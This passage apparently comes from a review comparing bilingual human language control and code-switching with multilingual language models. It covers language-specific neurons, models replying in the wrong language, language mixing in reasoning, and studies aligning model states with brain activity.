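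In 2013, Green and Jubin Abutalebi proposed the adaptive control hypothesis, which holds that the demands of controlling two languages depend on the social setting. People who use one language at home and the other at work mainly have to keep the unused language from interfering. The demands are greatest for people who use both languages in the same place but with different people, because they also have to notice who is listening, stop using one language and start using the other. Dense code-switchers need much less suppression because they can use words from either language. If the hypothesis is right, these groups should also differ on general tests of attention and control, but results have been mixed.

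### Neurons that change a model's language

A model usually continues in the language of its prompt, because its training text rarely changes language. To find the parts of the model involved, researchers have studied neurons, the individual units in the part of each layer that follows attention. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron was active on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages. They then scored how evenly its activity was spread across the languages, using the same kind of entropy formula that Harrasse and colleagues later applied to features. A low score means that the neuron is active mainly on one or two languages. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out those rarely active in any language. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, this gave about 23,000 neurons, mostly in the first few and last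 few layers, which fits the evidence from other methods that the middle layers are the most multilingual. Only 836 of these neurons belonged to English, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages.

When the researchers set the Chinese neurons to zero, GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. Switching off random neurons hardly changed the rating. The answers mixed traditional Chinese characters with English, although the question was in simplified characters. Sometimes the damage spread to another language. Switching off the French neurons lowered the rating for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, almost as much as switching off the Spanish ones did.

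Raising the neurons' activity had the opposite effect. The model originally answered 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian, but 99% after Tang and colleagues raised the activity of its Indonesian neurons to their average level for that language. For French, the figure rose from 73% to 90%. Most of the quality ratings improved slightly.

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) changed the output language without any prompt. For each language, they chose the 1,000 neurons whose activity best indicated that a text was in that language and the 1,000 whose activity best indicated that it was not. They then fixed all 2,000 at their typical values for that language, changing less than 1% of the model's neurons. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the intended language rose from 9% to 88% in a small XGLM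 model and from 12% to 93% in BLOOM, but only from 15% to 36% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

Fixing language neurons had a clearer effect on Llama-2 when the model had a task. Asked to translate an English sentence into an unnamed "target language", it copied the English. With the German neurons held at fixed values, it produced a German translation, and the same method worked for the other languages. A later study, *Neural FOXP2* (2026), points out that finding neurons associated with a language does not explain which language a model starts in by default, and tries to change that default.

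### Selecting one language or suppressing the other

These experiments show that certain neurons can influence the choice of language, but not that models inhibit the language they are not using. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so making one word more likely makes others less likely. Suppose that "dog" and the Dutch *hond* are the only candidates and have equal scores, so each has a probability of 50%. Raising the score for *hond* by 2 gives it a probability of 88%, and so does lowering the score for "dog" by 2. The output is therefore the same whether the change promotes the Dutch word or suppresses the English one.

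One of Kojima and colleagues' results looks more like suppression. In BLOOM, fixing only the neurons that best indicated Chinese reduced the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 1%, while fixing only those that best indicated the absence of Chinese raised the share to 89%. Keeping other languages' neurons quiet therefore seems to matter. But they may be quiet during Chinese text because nothing activates them, rather than because another part of the model suppresses them.

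To show inhibition, researchers would need to find a component that lowers the score for "dog" when the model should be writing Dutch. Removing the component should raise that score relative to tokens that belong to neither language, such as digits, while leaving the score for *hond* unchanged. The component should also have a larger effect when the English word is more strongly active, as Green's model requires.

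Researchers could adapt the three-language experiment into a behavioural test for models by giving a model matched lists of words in the orders German-English-German and French-English-German, then comparing the surprisal of the last word. If the model merely follows its context, surprisal should be lower in the first list, which already contains German. Higher surprisal in that list would parallel the human slowdown and be a sign of something like inhibition.

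### When a model replies in the wrong language

Models sometimes switch languages when the user doesn't want them to. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls this "language confusion". A model may answer an Arabic question entirely in English, change language for a few lines or insert a single foreign word. The researchers tested models on 15 languages. Some prompts called for a reply in the same language, while others were in English and asked for a reply in another language. The table shows the percentage of replies in which every line was in the right language.

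| Model | Same language as the prompt | Another requested language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

Llama 3 answered none of the Korean prompts entirely in Korean, while Llama 3.1 answered all of them in Korean. The researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Command models. GPT-4o scored similarly to those models, which suggests that the test did not favour Cohere's products much.

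Training a model to follow instructions mainly in English seems to be one cause of replies in the wrong language. Before this training, Llama 2 replied in the right language 98.5% of the time on average across six languages, including Arabic and Korean. Afterwards it did so only 6% of the time. Marchisio and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an early version of Command R. The rate at which it replied in the prompt's language fell from 86% to 78% with English-only examples, but rose to 98% when a tenth of the examples were in other languages. Complex prompts also made errors more common. When GPT-4o had to reply in a language other than the prompt's, it did so about 97% of the time on simple requests and 82% on complex ones.

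Temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, also affects whether it stays in the right language. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 lowered the share of Command R's replies without stray English words from 96.3% to 86.5%. In Japanese, the share fell to 74.5%. But even the lowest temperature, at which a model always takes the most probable token, does not prevent switching. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching, in a test meant to provoke confusion. The most probable token was in the wrong language 57% of the time, although one of the top three was nearly always in the right language.

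People make similar errors under some conditions. In 2014 Gollan and colleagues had 32 Spanish-English bilinguals read paragraphs aloud. The readers hardly ever said a word in the wrong language when the paragraph was in one language, but they sometimes did when it mixed the two haphazardly, for example saying *el* for "he". These errors mostly involved grammatical words and were most common when the word should have been in the speaker's stronger language. The early Llama models erred in the opposite direction, falling back on English, their strongest language, even when the whole prompt was in another language.

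### Which language should answer a mixed question?

*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (June 2026) still used the 2024 benchmark. Newer models also have trouble with prompts that mix languages. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found 335 real chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English, and users specified the reply language in only 45 of them.

Their test included 258 English questions containing Korean nouns, such as "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" ("warm-up set" and "exercise"). Human judges expected an English reply because English was the matrix language. The table shows how often the models replied in English, with and without an instruction to follow the matrix language.

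| Model | No instruction (%) | Told to follow the matrix language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4 | 41.5 |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3 | 45.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2 | 26.0 |

When Korean supplied the frame, the models replied in Korean more than 99% of the time. They also nearly always used the right language when the prompt named it, so they could write English but had trouble working out which language the user expected. A higher proportion of Korean characters or a Korean word at the end of the question made a Korean reply more likely. The pattern also appeared with Chinese. When an English question contained Chinese nouns, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8% of the time.

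Training OLMo 3.1 on 1,079 pairs of good and bad replies raised its success on the English-frame questions by 8 or 9 points (the paper's text and table give slightly different figures). It also helped with Chinese, which was not in the training examples. But success fell by about 4 points on tasks with an English instruction and a Korean text to work on.

A Korean reply to a mostly English question may be reasonable, because the user evidently knows some Korean. GPT-4o generated the mixed-language questions, and each had no earlier conversation. A bilingual person usually knows something about the other speaker, which is the kind of information that matters in the adaptive control hypothesis. Still, the judges said that for over 92% of the questions, a reply in the wrong language would at least make them specify the language next time.

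### Mixed languages in reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning before answering may also switch languages within that reasoning. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese-English model. It mixed languages on 77.4% of mathematics problems in Chinese and 0.6% of the same problems in English. A related model without the same reasoning training mixed languages on 8.8% of the Chinese problems. Li and colleagues think this training encourages mixing because it rewards a correct final answer, whatever language the reasoning is in. They acknowledge that the models also differed in other parts of their training.

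Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* that language mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. Mixing increased when they made logic puzzles harder, and was greater in science and mathematics than in other subjects. The final answers mostly stayed in the prompt's language.

Preventing models from mixing languages has lowered accuracy on some tasks and raised it on others. When Li and colleagues blocked English tokens, QwQ's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on Chinese versions of the mathematics problems but improved on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when its developers rewarded it for keeping to one language. Blocking tokens may itself do harm, because it can force the model to replace a familiar term such as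 "Pythagorean identity".

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of language can matter more than mixing. Three models did better on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles when they had to reason in either the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters. For Hindi, restricting them to the Latin alphabet brought relative gains of 44% to 115%. Allowing both scripts was no better than allowing just one.

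Li and colleagues also trained a small network to predict whether a switch would help, and used its predictions to block or force switches. This raised average accuracy by 1.6 points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 on the examination questions, but the gains varied considerably with how the researchers divided the problems into training and test sets.

### A framework for classifying the switches

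In April 2026, Lin and Jurgens proposed in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* that language switches in models' reasoning be classified by function, form and coherence. Function is the purpose of a switch, such as quoting the question or translating it. Form covers whether a word, a sentence or the whole text changes language, how often this happens and which language dominates. Coherence covers how natural the mixture sounds and whether the words have the right meaning. They based the categories on research into human code-switching and on about 7,000 pieces of reasoning from 15 models in 18 languages.

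Two of their measures of form are easy to confuse. Balance depends on how much of the text is in each language, while density is the proportion of neighbouring words that differ in language:

density = number of language changes ÷ (number of words − 1)

A 101-word text that changes from Hindi to English about halfway through is almost evenly balanced, but its density is only 0.01 because it switches once in 100 possible places. In a second collection of over 80,000 answers, those with a more balanced mix of languages were more often correct, while those with denser switching were slightly more often wrong. Density had made no significant difference in the first collection. Reasoning mainly in English and choosing words with the right meaning were also associated with correct answers.

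In both collections, mixtures that sounded more natural were associated with wrong answers. A language model rated their naturalness, and its ratings correlated only moderately (0.45) with an existing set of scores, so this finding needs checking against human judgements. The associations also do not show that a particular kind of switching caused the correct answers.

Lin and Jurgens then trained three models further. Training on examples of mixed-language reasoning changed the models' switching very little. Training on translation exercises with no reasoning in them changed it more and raised accuracy in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba by an average of 1.7 percentage points. This gain may have come partly from knowing these languages better, and not only from switching differently.

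### Do the models switch for human reasons?

Models switch languages in some of the ways that bilingual people do. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the model s1 reasoned almost entirely in English, and when it did switch, it was usually to quote a phrase from the question before discussing it. Bilingual people also quote others in the original language, or use a technical term that they know better in one language. Switching to a stronger language to solve a problem resembles a bilingual person doing arithmetic in the language of their schooling. In 2001 Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin found that Russian-English bilinguals retrieved newly learned exact sums faster in the language they had practised them in.

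Other patterns are less human-like. Arabic, Hindi and Thai questions often led to reasoning mostly in Chinese, though speakers of these languages would rarely have a reason to switch to Chinese. QwQ sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, which Li and colleagues compare to clearing one's mind, but it often still failed to solve the problem. Reasoning text also has no listener to include, exclude or amuse, so the social reasons for human switching hardly apply, except where a model has learned to imitate the switching they produce.

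### How people respond to a chatbot that switches

People notice how a chatbot switches languages in conversation. Geckt, Fricke and Wintner (2025), in *Strategies of code-switching in human–machine dialogs*, had 389 Spanish-English bilinguals play a game with a chatbot based on GPT-4, in which one player described a route on a map and the other drew it.

In the first experiment, the program changed the language of whole messages. When it did so at random, participants found communication harder and rated their enjoyment at 70 out of 100, compared with 84 when it left the messages alone. Always replying in a different language from the one the participant had just used did not significantly affect these ratings. Perhaps people adjust more easily to a consistent rule, even an odd one, than to random changes. None of the strategies significantly changed how long the games took or how accurate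 the routes were.

In the second experiment, the chatbot wrote in Spanish and the program replaced some nouns with English ones. Spanish-English bilinguals often say "el spoon", with the masculine article, although the Spanish word for "spoon" is feminine (*la cuchara*). They rarely say "la fork", because "fork" is masculine in Spanish (*el tenedor*). A third version kept the article that matched the Spanish noun, giving "la spoon" and "el fork".

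| Chatbot's language | Enjoyment (0–100) | Difficulty communicating (0–100) | Route error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish only | 86.0 | 37.3 | 3.1 |
| "La spoon" and "el fork" | 77.9 | 42.3 | 3.6 |
| "El spoon" | 84.1 | 31.7 | 2.2 |
| "La fork" | 74.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |

Participants drew significantly more accurate routes with "el spoon" than with Spanish alone. "La fork" made the game less enjoyable and communication harder, but the routes were as accurate as with Spanish alone. Geckt and colleagues conclude that ungrammatical switching made people less successful, which is a stronger claim than their comparison with Spanish alone supports. Each version also had different participants. The "el spoon" group rated their own Spanish highest, and the group that saw both "la spoon" and "el fork" rated theirs lowest, which may explain part of the difference between these two groups. The group that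 saw both "la spoon" and "el fork" also saw about twice as many English nouns as the other two groups with mixed messages.

The language the chatbot used affected how people wrote. Participants produced 17 mixed noun phrases when it used Spanish alone, but 110 when it wrote phrases like "el spoon". When it wrote phrases like "la fork", they produced 58 and almost stopped using the "el spoon" pattern. A few began to write phrases like "la fork", although most of the increase came from a small number of people.

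## What similar behaviour can and cannot show about mechanism

The chatbot wrote "el spoon", a phrase typical of Spanish-English bilinguals, only because a separate program had replaced its Spanish nouns with English ones. Its messages resembled bilingual speech but gave no evidence of how bilinguals produce it.

The chatbot was descriptively adequate, because it reproduced the human pattern, but not explanatorily adequate, because it did so for a different reason. Arthur Jacobs and Jonathan Grainger discussed such standards for models of reading in 1994, and Stefan Frank did so for models of multilingual sentence processing in 2021. Škrjanec and colleagues, including Frank, concluded that their best-matching Dutch-English model was only descriptively adequate, because it depended on a list of cognates.

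Removing the list would not be enough to identify the mechanism. In BIA+, a reader may recognise "winter" faster because the word is frequent or because its form and meaning overlap across the languages. Researchers can change either factor alone in BIA+, but giving "winter" a single embedding in the Dutch-English language models changed both.

A match in behaviour can still show that a mechanism is not necessary. The networks that Winther and colleagues trained showed a cognate advantage even though they had only one entry for each spelling, with no separate Dutch "winter" to become active alongside the English one. The advantage therefore does not require two active words. People may still activate both, and the fact that Russian speakers looked at the balloon when they heard "shark" is evidence that they do.

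### One number for each word

Surprisal badly underestimates some reading difficulties even within one language. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", readers tend to assume that the girl is doing the feeding, and then stumble at "was". Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, discuss an experiment with 2,000 participants, who took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words when the sentence was ambiguous. GPT-2's surprisal for those words rose by only about 4 bits. In ordinary sentences, each bit added about 2 milliseconds:

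predicted delay = 4 bits × 2 milliseconds per bit = 8 milliseconds

Perhaps models are less surprised because they can keep more interpretations open than people can. A word's probability is an average over the possible interpretations of the sentence so far:

P(word) = sum of P(word | interpretation) × P(interpretation)

Suppose that the usual interpretation has a probability of 0.95 and the correct one 0.05, and that "was" has a probability of 0.0001 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Its overall probability is about 0.005, or 7.6 bits of surprisal. A reader who had kept only the usual interpretation would have a surprisal of 13.3 bits. (These numbers are invented.)

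Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with models that explicitly track a sentence's possible grammatical structures. They varied the number of structures a model could keep from 1 to 1,000. Models that kept two to ten structures generally predicted larger garden-path effects than models that kept hundreds, but all the predicted delays were far too small. They were still too small when the researchers forced the models to keep only the wrong interpretation. This makes sense, because at 2 milliseconds per bit, a 300-millisecond delay would require 150 extra bits.

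They suggest that readers also have to repair their interpretation. In an earlier eye-tracking study by Timkey and others, surprisal accounted for the delay when readers did not go back over the sentence, but greatly underpredicted how often they went back.

Bilingual readers may make repairs like those garden-path sentences require, for example after a false friend or an unexpected switch. A small change in surprisal therefore doesn't mean that people will have little difficulty. Comparing the sizes of two effects can also mislead, because one may include rereading and the other may not. The garden-path results don't undermine the finding that surprisal predicts ordinary reading, or comparisons that concern only the direction of an effect.

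Surprisal also has no time course. Issam and colleagues used the same surprisal values to predict all four of their eye-movement measures. They found that bilingual models helped predict later measures but not first fixations, which helps show when a reader's first language matters but not when anything happens in the model. BIA+, by contrast, calculates how activation changes from one cycle to the next, so its predictions can be wrong about the timing of effects as well as their size.

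False friends pose a further problem. The surprisal of "brand" depends only on the words before it, so it is a poor measure of any conflict between the word's two meanings. Such a conflict should affect the model's predictions for the words that follow.

### What competition could mean in a transformer

In BIA+, English "room" and Dutch "room" compete by inhibiting each other over repeated cycles. A standard transformer makes one pass through its layers for each token, so "competition" in a transformer would have to mean something else.

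If "competition" refers to the model's probabilities, every word competes with every other. Raising the score of Dutch *hond* lowers the probabilities of "dog" and "Tuesday" by the same proportion, so this competition has nothing to do with meaning or translation.

Competition between meanings within the model's layers would be closer to the human case. Suppose that "brand" in a Dutch sentence activates features for both fire and commerce in the early layers, and that later layers weaken the commercial ones. Strengthening the commercial features should then make later words about fire less probable, and removing them should make those words more probable. Škrjanec and colleagues suggest examining attention and other internal activity as well as surprisal. Even a clear result would only show the order of processing across layers, and relating that order to the timing of human processing in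 milliseconds would require further evidence.

### Differences between the learners

The largest models learn from trillions of tokens. At a generous estimate of 11 million words a year, a person would need about 90,000 years to hear a trillion words. A shared grammar in such a model is therefore weak evidence that a person could learn one from exposure alone. This objection applies less to results from small models. Timkey and colleagues trained some of their models on 100 million words, a collection meant to approximate what a child receives before adulthood, and still found the gap in garden-path effects, so too much training text cannot be the main reason for it.

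People also learn words together with what they see, hear and do. A child who hears "dog" and *perro* for the same animal can connect the words through the animal, while a text-only model has to find the connection in patterns of words. In *Seeing the Advantage*, Merkx, Frank and Ernestus (2022) found that word representations trained with images explained part of the human data that text-based ones did not, even when the text-based ones were trained on huge collections of text.

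This difference matters most for conclusions about how two vocabularies become connected. The model that read two copies of English with no shared tokens could hardly use facts from one copy in the other, but unlike a person, it had no objects or events to help it match the words. Findings about word order depend less on perception, so this difference weakens them less.

A speaker who uses the wrong language in conversation may get a puzzled look and try again. Models trained only to predict text get no such feedback, so they are poor evidence about how people learn to control their languages. Later training on preferred replies adds limited feedback, but not a continuing relationship with a listener. This difference matters less for the reading experiments, because a person reading isolated sentences in a laboratory has no conversation partner either.

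Bilinguals may switch languages to include a grandparent, exclude a stranger or show that they belong to a group. A model can learn the resulting patterns without having those reasons, so its accuracy in predicting switches can't show why people switch. It can still show that the text contains enough information to predict where many switches occur.

### Models as experimental subjects

Despite these differences, models allow experiments that are impossible with people. Boguraev and colleagues point out that researchers cannot manipulate the human language system finely enough to test whether two languages use the same internal process. But researchers can change one direction in a model's internal state and see what happens in another language. Boguraev and colleagues present their results as hypotheses that might be tested in people.

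Khoe (2026), in *Bilingual syntax as implicit learning*, makes a similar case for simulated bilinguals. Khoe's models learn small artificial languages, and each sentence comes with a representation of its meaning. They therefore begin with something to express, unlike a model that only continues a text. Khoe lists three advantages:

- **Changing the language.** A researcher can create two versions of Dutch that differ only in where the verb comes in a passive, to test whether priming requires the same word order.
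- **Changing the learner.** Otherwise identical models can learn both languages from the start or one after the other.
- **Testing continuously.** The same simulated learner can take a test at many consecutive stages, whereas studies that follow people usually have only a few sessions.

Khoe also trains many separate models and treats each as a participant, so readers can see how much a result varies between learners.

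Simulations can produce specific predictions about people. In *Cross-language structural priming in recurrent neural network language models*, Frank trained five networks on Dutch and English and tested them with sentences such as "The wizard guards the king and the princess protects the prince with her life". At first, the wizard seems to be guarding both the king and the princess. A comma after "king" prevents this misreading. The networks had less trouble with an ambiguous sentence after another ambiguous one than after one with a comma, even when the two sentences were in different languages. This priming effect was slightly weaker between languages than within one. Frank notes that the prediction had yet to be checked against human reading data, and that few studies of priming between languages had measured reading times.

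A sceptic can reply that an experiment on a model is evidence only about that model. Applying the result to people assumes that the two work alike, which is what the experiment was supposed to help establish. Priming, for example, can arise in models in different ways. Frank simulated it by letting the networks continue to learn, so each prime changed their connections. Michaelov and colleagues found priming in transformers whose parameters stayed fixed, so the prime could affect the next sentence only as context. Psychologists disagree about a related question, whether priming in people comes from learning or temporary activation, and finding priming in a model cannot alone settle it.

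The sceptic can also object that researchers have many models to choose from. Only two of the six training schedules that Winther and colleagues used produced a cognate effect. If they had reported just one of those two, the match with human bilinguals would have looked much more general than it was.

The experiments are still useful, but these objections limit what counts as support. A prediction is more convincing if researchers make it before collecting human data and if a rival mechanism would produce a different result. Khoe studied whether language switches in Spanish sentences increase priming into English, both in simulations and in Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States.

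Patterns of breakdown can provide another test. Some people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, have more trouble with grammatical words than with content words, and others have the reverse. Khoe describes an earlier simulation in which damaging two different parts of a one-language version of the model produced a similar contrast. Matching both patterns is harder than matching normal speech alone. Researchers could make the same comparison with bilinguals who lose one language more than the other after brain damage.

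### Predicting brain activity

Researchers have also compared models' internal states with brain activity. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used recordings from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. For each brain region, the researchers fitted a formula that converted the states of multilingual BERT into predicted activity. They fitted it on eight parts of the story and tested it on the ninth:

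brain score = correlation between predicted and measured activity

The model predicted activity in many of the same brain regions in all three languages. The correlations were small but reliably above zero in many regions. The highest average for any listed brain network was 0.038.

The models' ability to predict brain activity depends little on what is distinctive about transformers. FastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence, predicted brain activity at least as well as multilingual BERT in all three languages. Context did add something, since in English BERT's last layer explained activity that its input embeddings did not in 46 of 416 regions. But the match did not progress from hearing areas in early layers to areas for more complex processing in later ones. Surprisal did not rise and fall with the brain scores across layers either. Yang and colleagues conclude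 that the scores probably reflect information about words and meanings that both systems contain, rather than a shared sequence of computations.

The scans would have missed many rapid changes because they were taken two seconds apart, long enough for several spoken words, and because blood oxygen responds slowly to brain activity. These results therefore cannot rule out a similarity in timing that faster methods might detect.

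In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) went beyond correlation by damaging the models. They used the same recordings and six models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. When they set to zero the 1% of parameters that mattered most across the three languages, the brain scores fell by 60%. But one model's perplexity also rose from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million, which means it could barely predict text. Removing random parameters did less harm, but the researchers acknowledge that the lower brain scores may partly reflect general damage.

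The effects of their more selective damage are easier to interpret. When they removed parameters that mattered mainly for one language, the models kept working, and the brain scores fell most for native speakers of that language. This is evidence that the models contain both shared and language-specific information relevant to predicting brain activity, but it does not show that the brain divides its work in the same way.

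The participants also come from three groups of native speakers, so similar responses across the groups do not show how two languages coexist in one person. The same limitation applies to *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages* (2025), which tests whether formulas fitted to listeners of one language also work for listeners of another.

*Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the bilingual case. The researchers trained a program to reconstruct the meaning of a story from brain activity. Their 227 participants included the same 112 listeners and six Chinese-English bilinguals. For the bilinguals, a program trained on responses to one language recovered meaning from responses to the other better than a control that received no brain data. In another test, the researchers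 trained the program on Chinese listeners and used it to identify which of 12 passages French speakers had heard. It did better than an untrained network, whether the passages were in French or English.

These results support the idea that the brain organises some meanings similarly across languages, including within a single bilingual person. Six people are too few to show how this varies with proficiency or age of learning. The three studies that share the 112 listeners are not three independent confirmations, because any peculiarity of those recordings or that story could affect them all.

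### Missing languages and models

Most of the controlled tests pair English with a European language. Boguraev and colleagues could use seven languages for all three of their constructions: English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian. Issam and colleagues included readers with a wider range of first languages, but their second language was always English. A result from Dutch and English may depend on the two languages' similar words, alphabets and word orders, and English is also the language many models know best.

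Tests without English would help separate these influences. A few exist, on Arabic and Hebrew words and on Turkish-German switching, but most parts of the comparison have no such tests. Human data are also scarce. Škrjanec and colleagues could test their models against only one earlier experiment with an established effect, and it concerned cognates. Reading experiments also leave out many heritage speakers.

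The models are also a narrow sample. Boguraev and colleagues used open models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, and Issam and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2. Companies do not release full word probabilities for the strongest commercial systems, so outside researchers cannot calculate surprisal for every word in a chosen sentence. They also cannot change the models' internal states without access to the parameters. They can still test the systems' answers, but the answers are less direct evidence about mechanism.

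The missing results are hard to predict. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model, which suggests that studies of small models may underestimate sharing in larger ones. But the models that predict text best are not the ones whose surprisal best fits human reading times, so a stronger model could share more between its languages and still match bilingual readers less well.
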